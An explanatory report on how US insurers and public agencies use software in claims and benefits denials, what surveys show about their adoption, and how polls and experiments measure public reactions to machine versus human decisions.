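# Public resistance to automated insurance and benefits denials, and the case for requiring human decisions

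## How claims are decided and where humans come in

An insurance claim is a request for payment under a policy. The insurer compares the request with the policy's terms, then pays it in full, pays part of it or refuses it. When people apply for disability payments, food assistance or unemployment benefits, an official or computer program at a public agency checks their circumstances against the eligibility rules. A denial is a decision not to pay a claim, approve a treatment or grant a benefit, in whole or in part. In US health insurance law, this is called an "adverse determination".

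Computers have long handled parts of the claims process. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), an overview from KFF, a US health policy research organization, software has in recent years become more capable of finding patterns in data and of processing and producing ordinary language. Health claims consist largely of data and ordinary language. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes rapid adoption by insurers and a public controversy fed by reports that the tools have led to wrongful denials. Many people say they want a person to decide. The practical effect of that would depend on where in the process the person is involved, because a claim passes through more people and programs than most patients see.

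### One claim, from request to final appeal

Joan Pratt and her insurance policy are invented for this example. She is 52, works in a warehouse and has had back pain for five weeks. Her doctor wants an MRI scan of her lower spine. Her insurer covers this after six weeks of physical therapy, or immediately if the patient shows signs of nerve damage. Pratt has had only four weeks of therapy, but her doctor's notes mention, in the middle of a paragraph about her poor sleep, that her left foot has started to drag. That is a sign of nerve damage, so under the policy she should get the scan now.

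The doctor's office sends the insurer a request with the records attached. At intake, software mostly handles paperwork. Insurers described this work in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a report by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which is made up of US state insurance regulators. They use software, or are considering it, to pull patient details from a chart, match them to the request and check that the records are complete. Vendors also sell doctors' offices tools that gather the documentation and fill in insurers' forms.

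The insurer next applies the coverage rules, checking whether Pratt's policy is in force, whether it covers scans, and whether this scan needs approval in advance. The answers are in the insurer's own records, and a program can settle these questions without anyone's judgment.

Pratt's scan needs prior authorization, which means the insurer will pay for it only if it approves the scan in advance. Prior authorization is one form of utilization review, in which an insurer checks that care is medically necessary. Insurers can also do this review during treatment, for instance to decide whether a patient still needs a hospital bed, or afterwards, when the bill arrives. KFF says prior authorization suits automation because there is a high volume of requests and each one requires documentation.

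Here software can do more than route requests. It can search the notes for evidence that Pratt meets the insurer's criteria, estimate how likely she is to meet them, and recommend or issue a decision. If it finds the dragging foot in the notes, it can approve the scan in seconds. Mello and colleagues think the case for automation is strongest for clear approvals like this, because insurers approve most requests anyway. If the software finds the four weeks of therapy but misses the foot, it might deny the request, or it might pass the file to a clinician, either without comment or with a summary and a note that the criteria are not met. In Pratt's case, a physician employed by the insurer receives the summary, sees no mention of the foot and signs the denial.

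A letter, which a language model can draft, gives the outcome, the reason and instructions for appeal. Pratt may not learn what part software played. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers disclose their use of AI to doctors and hospitals, and that only half have a process for deciding when to tell patients.

Pratt can then file an internal appeal, which asks the insurer to reconsider. Her doctor writes again and this time mentions the foot in the first line. Software can help both sides, by drafting the doctor's letter or by sorting and summarizing the file for the insurer. Human review means that someone with the power to change the outcome examines the case, whether before a decision is issued or on appeal. If the insurer refuses again, Pratt can seek external review by an independent clinician who can overrule it. That reviewer could also use software, but the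 purpose of this stage is to get a fresh judgment from someone with no stake in the first one.

Only a small fraction of denials are appealed, which Mello and colleagues blame partly on letters that patients struggle to understand. Patients who do appeal often win. In one study of Medicare Advantage, the private plans that contract with the US government to cover mostly older people, insurers wholly or partly reversed nearly 82% of the prior authorization denials that were appealed. Patients and doctors with strong cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so this figure shouldn't be read as the error rate for all denials.

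### Rules, predictive models and language models

This process can involve three kinds of software. Fixed rules are instructions that people wrote in advance, such as "deny if therapy lasted less than six weeks and no box for nerve damage is ticked." The same facts always produce the same result, and anyone with access to the rule can trace it. A predictive model is a formula that developers fit to past cases to produce a score, such as the probability that a request meets the criteria. If those cases are the insurer's own decisions, the model can repeat old mistakes, because it treats each past denial as correct. A language model reads and generates text. It can find a mention of a dragging foot in a badly organized note, which a fixed rule cannot, but it can also omit that detail from its summary or state something that is not in the chart. An insurer may well use all three on one claim,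 with a language model extracting the facts, a predictive model scoring them and a fixed rule turning the score into an outcome.

### Four arrangements of people and software

Whatever the technology, people and software can divide the decision in four main ways.

1. Software decides alone. The program denies Pratt's scan and no person judges the case at any point.
2. Software recommends and a person signs. The program proposes a denial, and the denial takes effect once a clinician approves it.
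3. A person decides with software's advice. A clinician goes through Pratt's record and forms a view, with the program's output as one input.
4. Software decides and a person hears the appeal. The program denies the scan, and a clinician looks at the case only if Pratt objects.

A decision is automated when software determines the outcome without a person judging the case. This includes a software denial that stands until someone appeals. Cases where a physician signs off on the software's result are harder to classify, because an organization chart doesn't show whether she decided the case or only signed it. She decides only if she has the time, information and independence to reach a different answer. Without them, her sign-off is nominal review, and the software has in effect made the decision.

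Regulators' categories do not capture this difference. The guidance for NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Private Passenger Auto Survey* (2021) asked insurers to classify their models as automation (no human intervention), augmentation (the model suggests an answer to a human who decides) or support (the model provides information without suggesting a decision). A model that suggests a denial counts as augmentation whether the physician studies Pratt's chart or signs forty denials in a morning. Even a model classified as support may have written the summary that left out the foot.

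The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes draft guidance directing state examiners to consider whether a reviewer has real authority to reverse a decision and is qualified to evaluate the software, and whether the insurer can show that review works, for example through the rate at which reviewers override the software. Override rates are hard to interpret, because a reviewer who never overrides the software may be rubber-stamping its decisions or may be working with a program that is usually right.

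### How common automation is

The most widely cited figure is that 84% of large US health insurers use AI. It comes from the NAIC health survey, which sixteen states sent out in October 2024 and 93 companies answered. Of these, 78 said they were using AI or machine learning at the time, and eight more were planning or exploring it, which brings the total to 92%. People often confuse the two percentages. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) gives 84% as the share using, planning or exploring AI, but the survey's own table shows it as current use alone.

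The 92% figure is the right one for comparing health insurance with other kinds, because regulators' headline numbers for those also include insurers that are only planning or exploring the use of AI. Humphreys (2025) compares the figures in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* and warns that the definitions differ. The health and life insurance surveys counted generalized linear models, a long-established statistical technique that weighs several factors to predict an outcome, but the auto and home surveys did not.

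| Insurance | Survey year | Companies | Using, planning or exploring AI | Generalized linear models counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | 2021 | 193 | 88% | No |
| Home | 2022–23 | 194 | 70% | No |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% | Yes |
| Health | 2024–25 | 93 | 92% | Yes |

An insurer that reports "using AI" in these surveys may be using it for targeted advertising or fraud detection rather than to decide claims. The health survey also excluded scorecards that use a fixed formula to turn a person's characteristics into a decision. An insurer could therefore use such a formula to deny Pratt's scan automatically, with no person involved, and truthfully report that it did not use AI to do so.

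Of the 76 companies selling individual health policies, 52 (68%) were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 29 of them had it in production. For denial, the numbers were nine (12%) and four. The NAIC report's executive summary overstates the 12% by describing those companies as ones that "use" AI for denying, when five of the nine were still at the research stage. The figure of 29 for approval is also uncertain, because only 18 companies said in answer to a different question in the same survey that they had AI in production for prior authorization at all.

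The large gap between approving and denying is consistent with insurers' comments. One insurer described a model that was meant to approve requests or send them to a human for normal review, but never to deny them. This keeps a person involved in every denial, but software still determines which cases that person sees, and in some companies it also prepares the record they work from. Four companies out of 76 is therefore a poor measure of how much software shapes denials.

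Companies also estimated in the survey what share of their algorithms ran with no human intervention. Of the 84 that answered, 54 said zero and 21 said 5%; two said 75%. These are shares of algorithms across the whole business, and one algorithm may process far more claims than another. One respondent complained that the question was badly worded for roughly this reason. Insurers also reported these figures themselves, and the states had agreed not to use the answers to judge compliance with the law.

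Auto and home insurers have gone further in using AI for some claims tasks, but they hardly use it to deny claims. In the auto survey, 70% of companies reported using AI in claims (Mondaq, 2022). *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) found that 54% of home insurers did so, mostly to sort incoming claims, recover costs from a party at fault and assess photographs of damage. Fifty auto insurers used AI to help determine settlement amounts, compared with two home insurers. Only a couple of home insurers were researching its use for approving or denying claims. The NAIC found that auto insurers' software tended to assign claims to staff automatically but to advise a person on the amount to pay.

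Using data from the credit rating agency Moody's, Recamara (2026) reported in October, in *AI now mainstream at North American insurers*, that two-thirds of insurers and brokers had AI in production across core operations. Because the figure combines insurers with brokers, it doesn't show whether health insurers' use of AI has risen or fallen since early 2025. It also doesn't count denials separately.

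### Acceptance, legitimacy and accuracy

Whether people accept a decision is separate from whether it is correct. If Pratt gets her denial and simply books two more weeks of therapy, she has accepted a wrong decision. If her foot had been fine all along, the policy would have required six weeks of therapy and the denial would have been correct, but she might still have been furious about it for a year. Researchers need surveys and experiments to measure acceptance, and an audit of case files to measure correctness.

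A decision is accurate if it matches what the policy, the law or the medical facts required. These standards can conflict. If a six-week rule is poor medicine, a program can apply it perfectly and still make the wrong medical decision for a patient. Anyone who claims that software is "more accurate" than a reviewer therefore needs to say which standard they mean.

Whether Pratt is right to accept the decision is a further question, one of legitimacy. She might agree that the policy did not cover her scan but object that a program was not entitled to decide, or she might accept that the insurer's physician was entitled to decide but think the physician made a mistake. Social scientists measure perceived legitimacy, the belief that a decision-maker is entitled to decide and that its decisions ought to be accepted. A poll can show how many people hold that belief, but whether they have good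 grounds for it depends on other things, such as whether the insurer gave reasons and whether Pratt had a real chance to contest them.

Critics cite public anger at automated denials as proof that the denials are mistaken, and successful appeals as proof that machines should not decide claims. Successful appeals suggest that something went wrong in those cases, but not that software caused it. Mello and colleagues point to evidence that many claims decisions are wrong, whether made by human reviewers or by older, non-AI programs.

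## What opinion surveys say about AI in claims decisions

In most polls, a majority of people do not want software to make the final decision in cases like Joan Pratt's. The size of the majority depends heavily on the question. Few pollsters have asked about insurance claims; they more often ask about doctors, employers, lenders or AI in general.

The polling company YouGov asked about claims in an online poll of 1,181 American adults on 21–24 March 2025. In its article, YouGov describes the respondents as people with health insurance, but in its method note it says it weighted the sample to represent all US adults, so it is unclear which group the percentages describe. YouGov asked respondents how much they trusted AI to handle six tasks.

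| Task | Trust AI | Distrust AI |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying preventive care or wellness programs | 43% | 41% |
| Recommending coverage | 41% | 44% |
| Detecting fraud | 41% | 42% |
| Customer support | 38% | 47% |
| Submitting claims | 35% | 50% |
| Evaluating and approving claims | 30% | 55% |

YouGov interprets the results as showing that people trust AI more when it advises than when it decides. The top and bottom rows of the table fit that interpretation, but the middle rows fit it less well. Half of respondents distrusted AI to submit claims, even though that is paperwork. Fraud detection can lead an insurer to refuse payment, yet opinion on it was evenly split, perhaps because people picture someone else's fraud. The tasks also differ in what is at stake. A bad suggestion about a wellness program does a patient little harm, so some of the 13-point gap in trust between the top and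 bottom rows may reflect the stakes rather than who decides.

YouGov also asked about *approving* claims, which is the outcome patients hope for. It did not ask separately about denying them.

### Assistance and the final say

*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a Rutgers University survey of 5,154 US adults, conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026, that asked how far AI should be involved in particular decisions. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide, with no person supervising, who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. More would let it assist without making the final decision, but only 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% said AI should not be used at all. A rule that lets software recommend a denial if a person signs it would therefore fall well short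 of what about half of these respondents wanted.

The researchers used an online sample that was not randomly selected, though they weighted it to match the population. They did not name insurance claims among the decisions, and the closest one they did name was medical priority. Even among people who used AI daily, 48% described themselves as worried about it, compared with half of all adults.

In a Johns Hopkins University poll of 2,122 US adults, more than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). Support reached 79% for cases in which an AI "decides against you", compared with about 73% for government in general, so an unfavorable decision raised support only slightly from an already high level. But a right to deal with a person is weaker than a right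 to have a person decide. An agency could satisfy the right to deal with a person by providing a call-center worker who explains the program's denial but cannot change it.

Many people also want to know when AI is involved. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from 22–28 June. Of these, 72% said it was extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider tell them about using AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say over whether it was used. A majority (56%) wanted to be told even if AI only scheduled their appointments. Pew asked about healthcare providers, and people may well feel differently about insurers. In the Rutgers survey, 76% wanted companies in general to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers.

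### Benefits decisions in Britain and Australia

Surveys outside the United States have asked more directly about public benefits. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents between 25 October and 24 November 2024 for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). They drew the sample from a randomly recruited panel and interviewed 222 people by telephone, including some who do not use the internet.

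Respondents considered several uses of AI, including assessing eligibility for welfare benefits such as Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age. In separate questions, 47% thought this use would be beneficial and 59% were concerned about it. By comparison, 86% saw a benefit in using AI to assess cancer risk from a scan. Concern about the welfare use was up from 44% in 2022/23, although the institute warns that the two samples were put together differently. Only 18% had heard of AI being used this way before the survey, so most were giving a first reaction.

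In the same survey, many more respondents were uncomfortable with AI making decisions than opposed it outright. Asked about AI making decisions that affect their lives, 63% said they were not comfortable. Another question stated that AI systems often aim to be faster and more accurate than people but cannot always explain their decisions, and asked respondents to choose from a set of statements. Of these respondents, 37% chose the statement that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them, while only 8% put accuracy ahead of explanation.

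In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the US and UK to measure how much error they would accept in return for a faster answer. *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024), an earlier version of the study using data from 2022, describes the method. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely an AI program). In the US scenarios, public servants took eight weeks to decide. The program was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 percentage points more applicants.

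On average, Americans answering for themselves accepted about 2.4 extra percentage points of wrongful rejections for each week saved. In the UK, where the question was about Universal Credit and the baseline wait was four weeks, the figure was about 5 points. These figures reflect how people weighed speed against error and do not mean that they wanted the program. When UK participants considered a program exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, their average answer was 45.4, a mild preference for the public servants. Few other survey results compare a machine with a person doing the same job equally well.

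Averages like these can mislead because most of the public does not claim welfare, so a national poll on automated benefits decisions mostly reflects the views of people who don't claim. Only about a fifth of the US sample did. In both countries, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the program decide, by an average of nearly six points on the scale. Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants would be, even in the UK, where Dong and colleagues paid them for accurate guesses.

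An older Australian survey also found less support for AI in welfare than for AI in general. *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services* (Isbanner, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2022) reports answers collected in March 2020, the year after a successful court challenge to "robodebt", the government's automated welfare debt scheme. An estimated 60% of Australians supported developing AI, but 31% to 39% supported it in the specific social service scenarios. When asked to choose, four in five valued "more human contact and discretion" over "quicker, more convenient, more accurate" services. Yet when people rated the qualities of an AI service one at a time, accuracy was consistently the most important. The choice question grouped accuracy with speed and convenience, so it cannot show whether people would give up accuracy for human contact.

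### Approving, denying and speeding up

In one American poll, 65% of respondents liked their health plan using AI for claims, but in another, 65% strongly supported banning health insurers from using AI to deny claims.

The favorable result comes from a survey of 600 insured adults commissioned by Zyter|TruCare, which sells software to health plans. TechTarget's *7 in 10 patients concerned AI will drive unfair claims denials* reports that respondents liked the use of AI for "functions like claims processing and prior authorization", but 67% also feared that AI could unfairly deny them care. If both results cover the whole sample, at least 32% of respondents held both views. The views are compatible, since a patient can welcome fast approvals and still fear an automated denial. Half of respondents said they trusted a human claims analyst more than AI.

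MIRS's *65% Of Michiganders Don't Want AI Used To Deny Insurance Claims* (2026) reports support for a ban on AI denials in a poll of 641 registered Michigan voters. Public Policy Polling carried out the poll on 26–27 June for Progress Michigan, a progressive group that wants a human to have the final say on claims. Strong support for a ban was 69% among Democrats, 67% among independents and 58% among Republicans. The margin of error was 3.9 points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so the exact differences between parties are uncertain, but the proposal clearly had support across party lines. The question concerned only denials, so the result does not show opposition to all AI in claims. Progress Michigan paid for the poll and the result favors its position, just as the 65% approval favored Zyter|TruCare.

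Speed is the benefit insurers can most easily offer in return. Verasight's *Faster claims approval is what Americans want most from health insurers* reports a survey of 1,000 people conducted on 6–16 March 2026. Asked how an insurer could add value besides lowering costs, 44% included faster approval of claims and treatments among the most important ways, and 24% included knowledgeable and empathetic customer service. Here too the question was about faster approval. Verasight did not ask whether people would like a faster denial or would accept more mistakes to get an answer sooner.

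None of these pollsters asked comparable groups the approval and denial versions of the same question, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the wording, though probably a large part does.

### Physicians

Doctors' offices file most of the paperwork and see far more denials than any one patient does. The American Medical Association (AMA), the profession's main lobby group in the US, polled 1,000 practicing physicians for its 2024 prior authorization survey. *Physicians warn that AI will undermine judgment, increase prior authorization denials* (Medical Economics, 2025) reports that 61% were concerned that AI was leading to more denials, and 75% said denials had increased over the past five years.

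Physicians have a stake in this issue. Those surveyed completed an average of 39 prior authorizations a week, which took them and their staff 13 hours, and the AMA campaigns to reduce that burden whether or not AI is involved. Physicians are well placed to notice a rise in denials but much less able to identify the cause, because most insurers do not tell doctors when they use AI. The 61% figure therefore measures suspicion and shouldn't be used as evidence that software has raised the denial rate. Medical Economics also describes "overwhelming support" for regulating insurers' AI because 49% of physicians ranked it among their top three priorities, but a ranking against other issues is weak evidence of how many support regulation.

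### The machine, the denial and the insurer

People can give the same answer to a poll and mean different things by it. If a pollster had called Joan Pratt on the day her denial arrived, and she had said that she distrusted AI to evaluate claims, she might have meant that software misses things, that her insurer would use any tool to save money, or simply that she wanted her scan.

Many Americans are unhappy with insurance denials, regardless of whether AI is involved. In July 2025, KFF found that 73% of adults considered insurers' delays and denials a major problem and another 21% a minor one. Becker's *Where the public stands on prior authorization* gives the sample as 1,283 adults. KFF polled 1,426 adults in January 2026, and its *People View Prior Authorization as Greatest Burden in Navigating the Health System* (2026) reports that 32% of people with insurance called prior authorization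 a major burden, compared with 23% for understanding their bills and 20% for getting appointments. The Commonwealth Fund's *How health insurance coverage denials affect Americans* lists uncertainty over whether an insurer will pay for care among the main concerns of privately insured patients.

Pollsters rarely pair a question like YouGov's with one about how much people trust their insurer's staff to evaluate and approve claims. If half of respondents distrusted the staff too, the 55% who distrusted AI would be weak evidence of an objection to machines in particular. Even with both questions, pollsters would still need to describe the same denial, with the same reasons, once from a program and once from a person. Experiments, including a survey experiment by the research organization RAND, are better suited to that comparison.

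Polls also don't show what people will do. The best available figure on switching comes from a 2025 survey by Insurity, which sells software to property and casualty insurers (those that cover homes and cars, among other things). In that survey, 44% of consumers said they would be less likely to buy from an insurer that publicly used AI, according to Insurance Business' *P&C policyholders warm to AI tools, but not to AI decision-makers* (2026). They were stating an intention, and the underlying opinion seems unsettled. The share who thought it a good idea for their insurer to use AI fell from 29% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, when the question asked about using AI "to improve services".

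To act on such an intention, customers would also need to know that their insurer used AI. In healthcare, 46% of the people Yam and colleagues surveyed were unsure whether their providers had used it, and only 16% said their providers had. Patients insured through an employer may have no other insurer to switch to.

People can also misjudge what would reassure them. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 65% said that procedures for appealing AI decisions would make them more comfortable with the technology. Dong and colleagues tested a similar assurance in their UK study by telling some participants that claimants could seek redress if they thought a rejection was unfair. Those participants believed more strongly that they could appeal, but they were no more willing to let the program decide.

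## Experiments comparing denials by machines and by people

Suppose a researcher shows Joan Pratt's denial letter to a thousand people, telling a random half that a program made the decision and the other half that a physician did. If nothing else changes, a clear difference between the two groups' reactions must come from what they were told about who made the decision, an effect that polls cannot isolate.

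An experiment on denials alone can show that people take a denial worse from a machine. It can't show whether the bad news has anything to do with it, since the same people might be just as cool toward an approval from a machine. Some researchers therefore use a two-by-two design with four groups of participants: a person grants the request, a machine grants it, a person denies it or a machine denies it. They then calculate the interaction from the average rating in each group:

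(human granted − machine granted) − (human denied − machine denied)

Each bracket is the machine's disadvantage in points. If people rate a machine one point below a person for both approvals and denials, the interaction is zero, and they think less of machines whatever the decision. If they rate it one point lower for approvals but three points lower for denials, the interaction is −2, as one would expect if people particularly resented automated denials. A positive interaction means that the machine compares better with a person when it denies than when it approves.

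### Workplace disputes

Choi and Chao's *For Me or Against Me?* (2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 participants in total, and two of the experiments used this design. In one, 177 students at a university in Asia imagined being interns in a dispute with another intern over credit for a project and an offer to return to the company. Either a human resources manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute. In the other, 421 American adults imagined a similar dispute with a coworker over a bonus. Participants rated how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision-maker was on a seven-point scale.

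The table shows average ratings relative to those for a manager who decided in the participant's favor, calculated from Choi and Chao's regression results.

| Decision | Internship dispute | Bonus dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Human, granted | 0 | 0 |
| Machine, granted | −0.23 | −0.31 |
| Human, denied | −1.84 | −2.35 |
| Machine, denied | −1.12 | −1.82 |

Participants who lost thought the machine was fairer than the manager. In the internship dispute, the machine's fairness rating was 0.23 lower than the manager's when the request was granted and 0.72 higher when it was denied, so the interaction is 0.23 + 0.72 = 0.95. In the bonus dispute, the machine's rating was 0.31 lower for favorable decisions and 0.53 higher for unfavorable ones, so the interaction is 0.84. The differences for unfavorable decisions were statistically significant, but the small differences for favorable ones could be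 due to chance.

The outcome mattered much more than the decision-maker. Losing lowered the manager's rating by 1.84 points among the students and by 2.35 among the American adults. Replacing the manager with an AI offset less than half of that drop in the internship dispute and less than a quarter in the bonus dispute.

In two further experiments, one with 248 Americans and one with 638 people mostly from Europe and Africa, participants imagined causing a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. The manager or the AI then let them off, suspended them for three months or dismissed them. The AI had a clear advantage only when it dismissed them. Participants who thought the decision-maker was fairer were more willing to accept the decision and stay committed to the company. This indirect effect of the AI on acceptance, through perceived fairness, doesn't establish that people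 accepted the AI's decisions more overall, because an AI could seem fairer and still put people off for other reasons.

One of the six experiments had real but small consequences. Choi and Chao had 218 students practice clicking on dots as they appeared on a screen. All the students were then told that their performance was unsatisfactory and that they had to do five more practice rounds, however well they had done. Those who believed an AI had judged them rated the judgment as fairer than those who believed a research assistant had. Students who gave higher fairness ratings also tended to score better in the final round.

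In the last experiment, 1,092 people read that they had lost the bonus dispute. Some of those assigned to the AI also read that such systems can learn to copy managers' biased decisions. Compared with the average of all three groups, the AI scored 0.14 points higher without the warning and 0.01 higher with it, which puts the manager about 0.15 lower. The AI's lead over the manager was therefore a little over half as large with the warning as without it. Choi and Chao conclude that reminders of bias weaken the AI's advantage, but they found no significant difference between the AI with the warning and either the AI without it or the manager, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

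In this experiment, the manager and the AI also had the same information, the company's policies and procedures. The AI's lead was about 0.29 points, compared with 0.53 in the earlier bonus dispute. Some of the earlier lead may have come from describing the AI as having ten years of data, but the two experiments' participants also came from different countries, which could explain some of the difference.

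### Acceptances and better offers

*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports, from ten studies, that customers whose applications succeed are less pleased if an algorithm rather than a person made the decision. The difference was smaller for rejections, which again gives a positive interaction.

Choi and Chao's positive interaction arose differently, because their participants hardly distinguished between the manager and the AI when they won but rated the AI as fairer when they lost. Yalcin and colleagues' results imply only that having a person decide makes less difference to a rejection than to an acceptance, not that customers like being rejected by an algorithm.

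*How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes interviews with and surveys of managers from several industries. Most expected customers to react worse to a rejection by an algorithm than to one by a person, but to react similarly to acceptances. The researchers then studied loan, membership and other applications and found the opposite pattern. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, explained in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms?* that people who get bad news blame the decision-maker, whether it is a person or an algorithm.

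If insurance customers react the same way, health insurers that automate approvals and leave denials to people are using software for the decisions where customers most value a human. The drawback is probably small, because a patient whose scan is approved in seconds has little to complain about.

Garvey, Kim and Duhachek found in *Bad News?* that customers responded better to an AI than to a person when an offer was worse than expected. The reverse was true when the offer was better than expected. The researchers looked at willingness to buy, satisfaction and intentions to use the company again. They give the example of an Uber passenger whose trip home costs three times as much as the trip out. They argue that the passenger would be more likely to accept the price from an AI, because people do not think of a machine as selfish.

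Garvey and colleagues advise companies to use AI to deliver bad news, including rejections. They also call this an ethical dilemma, since a company could use AI to get customers to accept poor offers. Their finding is weak evidence that an insurer's automated denials are acceptable. If people object less to a machine's bad decision because they don't suspect a motive, fewer complaints may only mean that fewer people have noticed a problem.

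The same problem arises with discrimination. According to earlier research that Choi and Chao review, people generally think algorithms are less likely than humans to discriminate, and are less outraged when an algorithm does. That difference in outrage is a reaction to who discriminated, and doesn't make the discrimination less serious.

### RAND's experiment on hiring and unemployment benefits

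RAND researchers found a large difference in the opposite direction. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked a representative sample of 5,000 people in the US to read two short scenarios. In one, an organization turned down a well-qualified job applicant after assessing a resume and a video interview. In the other, a state agency wrongly flagged an eligible applicant for unemployment benefits as potentially fraudulent and denied the claim. For each scenario, the researchers randomly assigned respondents to a version with an AI algorithm or one with human staff.

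| Respondents who thought the process... | Hiring: AI | Hiring: human | Benefits: AI | Benefits: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was unfair | 65.3% | 23.4% | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| might pick the wrong candidates or make too many errors | 79.8% | 59.8% | 72.4% | 56.1% |
| was not transparent | 60.0% | 50.9% | 60.2% | 45.8% |
| might be biased against certain groups | 55.3% | 52.5% | 47.1% | 44.1% |

Treyger and colleagues call the difference in perceived fairness an "algorithmic penalty". They avoid the term "algorithm aversion" because it usually describes people's reluctance to choose or rely on an algorithm, and their respondents had no choice. The penalty was about 42 percentage points for hiring and 28 for benefits.

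Respondents mostly doubted the AI's accuracy and, to a lesser extent, its transparency. They were only about three points more likely to suspect it of bias, and for benefits that difference was not statistically significant. Among respondents who considered the hiring process unfair, more suspected bias when people had made the decision (73%) than when the AI had (63%). The penalty for hiring was larger among non-Hispanic White respondents (45 points) than among Hispanic and non-White respondents (37 points).

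The benefits scenario is the closest of these experiments to an insurance claim, but its 28-point penalty is best treated as approximate because everyone read the hiring scenario first, so about half had just read about an AI turning someone down. The comparison is cleaner among respondents who had read the human version of the hiring scenario. Of these, 65% considered the AI's benefits process unfair and 40% considered the human one unfair, a penalty of about 25 points.

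The two versions also differed in more than who made the decision. In the AI version, the algorithm flagged the application, while in the human version the flag came from "the agency's application review process". Agency officials appeared earlier in the text, but none of them made the mistake, so readers of the human version had only a procedure to blame instead of an obvious culprit like the algorithm. This could have made the AI look worse, though probably not by enough to explain a penalty of 25 points.

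Both scenarios ended badly for the applicant, so the experiment could not test whether the effect of using AI instead of a person depends on the outcome. Respondents might have thought the AI just as unfair if it had hired the applicant or paid the benefits.

### Appeals and lawsuits

Treyger and colleagues also wanted to know whether people would give up on challenging a decision if no person had made it. They asked respondents to imagine being the applicant and say how likely they would be to take various actions. The published comparison covers only respondents who thought the process was unfair.

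In the benefits scenario, 87% of those who read about the AI were likely to file a complaint or appeal, compared with 80% of those who read about human staff. They were also more likely to join a class action (61% vs. 56%), but not significantly more likely to file an individual lawsuit (43% vs. 41%). In the hiring scenario, only willingness to join a class action differed significantly (48% vs. 42%). The evidence that people are more willing to sue over a machine's decision is therefore limited to class actions.

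Even these differences are hard to interpret. Seventy percent of the AI group thought the benefits process was unfair, but only 41.5% of the human group did, so the comparison is between a broad group of critics and a narrower one. The people who objected to the human process may have been unusually ready to challenge authority. Respondents also reported only what they intended to do. Few patients appeal real denials, so the 87% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many would appeal if a program denied their claim.

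People may feel differently about a machine that decides appeals. *Consumers in the Age of AI* (2022), a dissertation that includes the ten studies on acceptances and rejections, also reports two experiments on algorithmic judges. Participants trusted algorithmic judges less than human ones and were less inclined to go to court if an algorithm would decide the case. An insurer that used software for both denials and appeals might therefore receive fewer appeals, for reasons unrelated to the quality of its decisions.

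After the scenarios, Treyger and colleagues asked about AI in general. Among respondents who had read only about human decisions, 57% agreed that AI decisions about individuals need greater oversight, compared with 80% of those who had read two AI scenarios. Respondents who thought an AI's decision was unfair also had a lower opinion of AI decision-making generally, but those who thought a human decision was unfair did not think less of human decision-making. Reading a few paragraphs about someone else's bad experience moved opinion considerably, which is a reason to be careful with polls taken just after a scandal about automated denials.

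### Rejection letters with and without a reason

Human decision-makers also fared better in a newer experiment, but much of their advantage disappeared when the applicant got a reason. In *Rejected by an AI?*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025) asked 921 working-age Austrians to imagine applying for a job as a senior marketing manager, having an interview with overly personal questions and getting a rejection email. Either an AI chatbot or a human recruiter conducted the interview and chose who advanced. Half of the emails gave no reason. The others said the top candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience, as well as experience in senior management and the industry.

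Participants rated the decision from 1 to 5, with these averages:

| Rating | AI, no reason | Human, no reason | AI, reason | Human, reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.23 |
| Fairness of the process | 1.70 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 2.32 |
| Personal treatment | 1.69 | 2.06 | 2.21 | 2.26 |
| Willingness to recommend the company | 1.49 | 1.75 | 1.86 | 1.94 |

The AI scored 0.26 to 0.42 points below the recruiter when neither gave a reason, and 0.05 to 0.22 points below when both did. Giving a reason raised ratings of the outcome and of personal treatment significantly more for the AI than for the recruiter. The pattern was similar for the other two ratings, but it could be due to chance. An AI that gave a reason scored about as well as a recruiter who gave none, and slightly better on treatment and willingness to recommend.

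Every group's average was below 3, the middle of the scale. As in the workplace disputes, people mostly disliked losing, and Malin and colleagues had also told them that the interview went badly.

Participants in the AI groups imagined a chatbot asking them intrusive questions in that interview as well as rejecting them, so they may have objected to the interview more than to the decision. Because Pratt never interacts with the program that reads her file, her experience would be closer to that of an applicant whose resume goes through a screening program.

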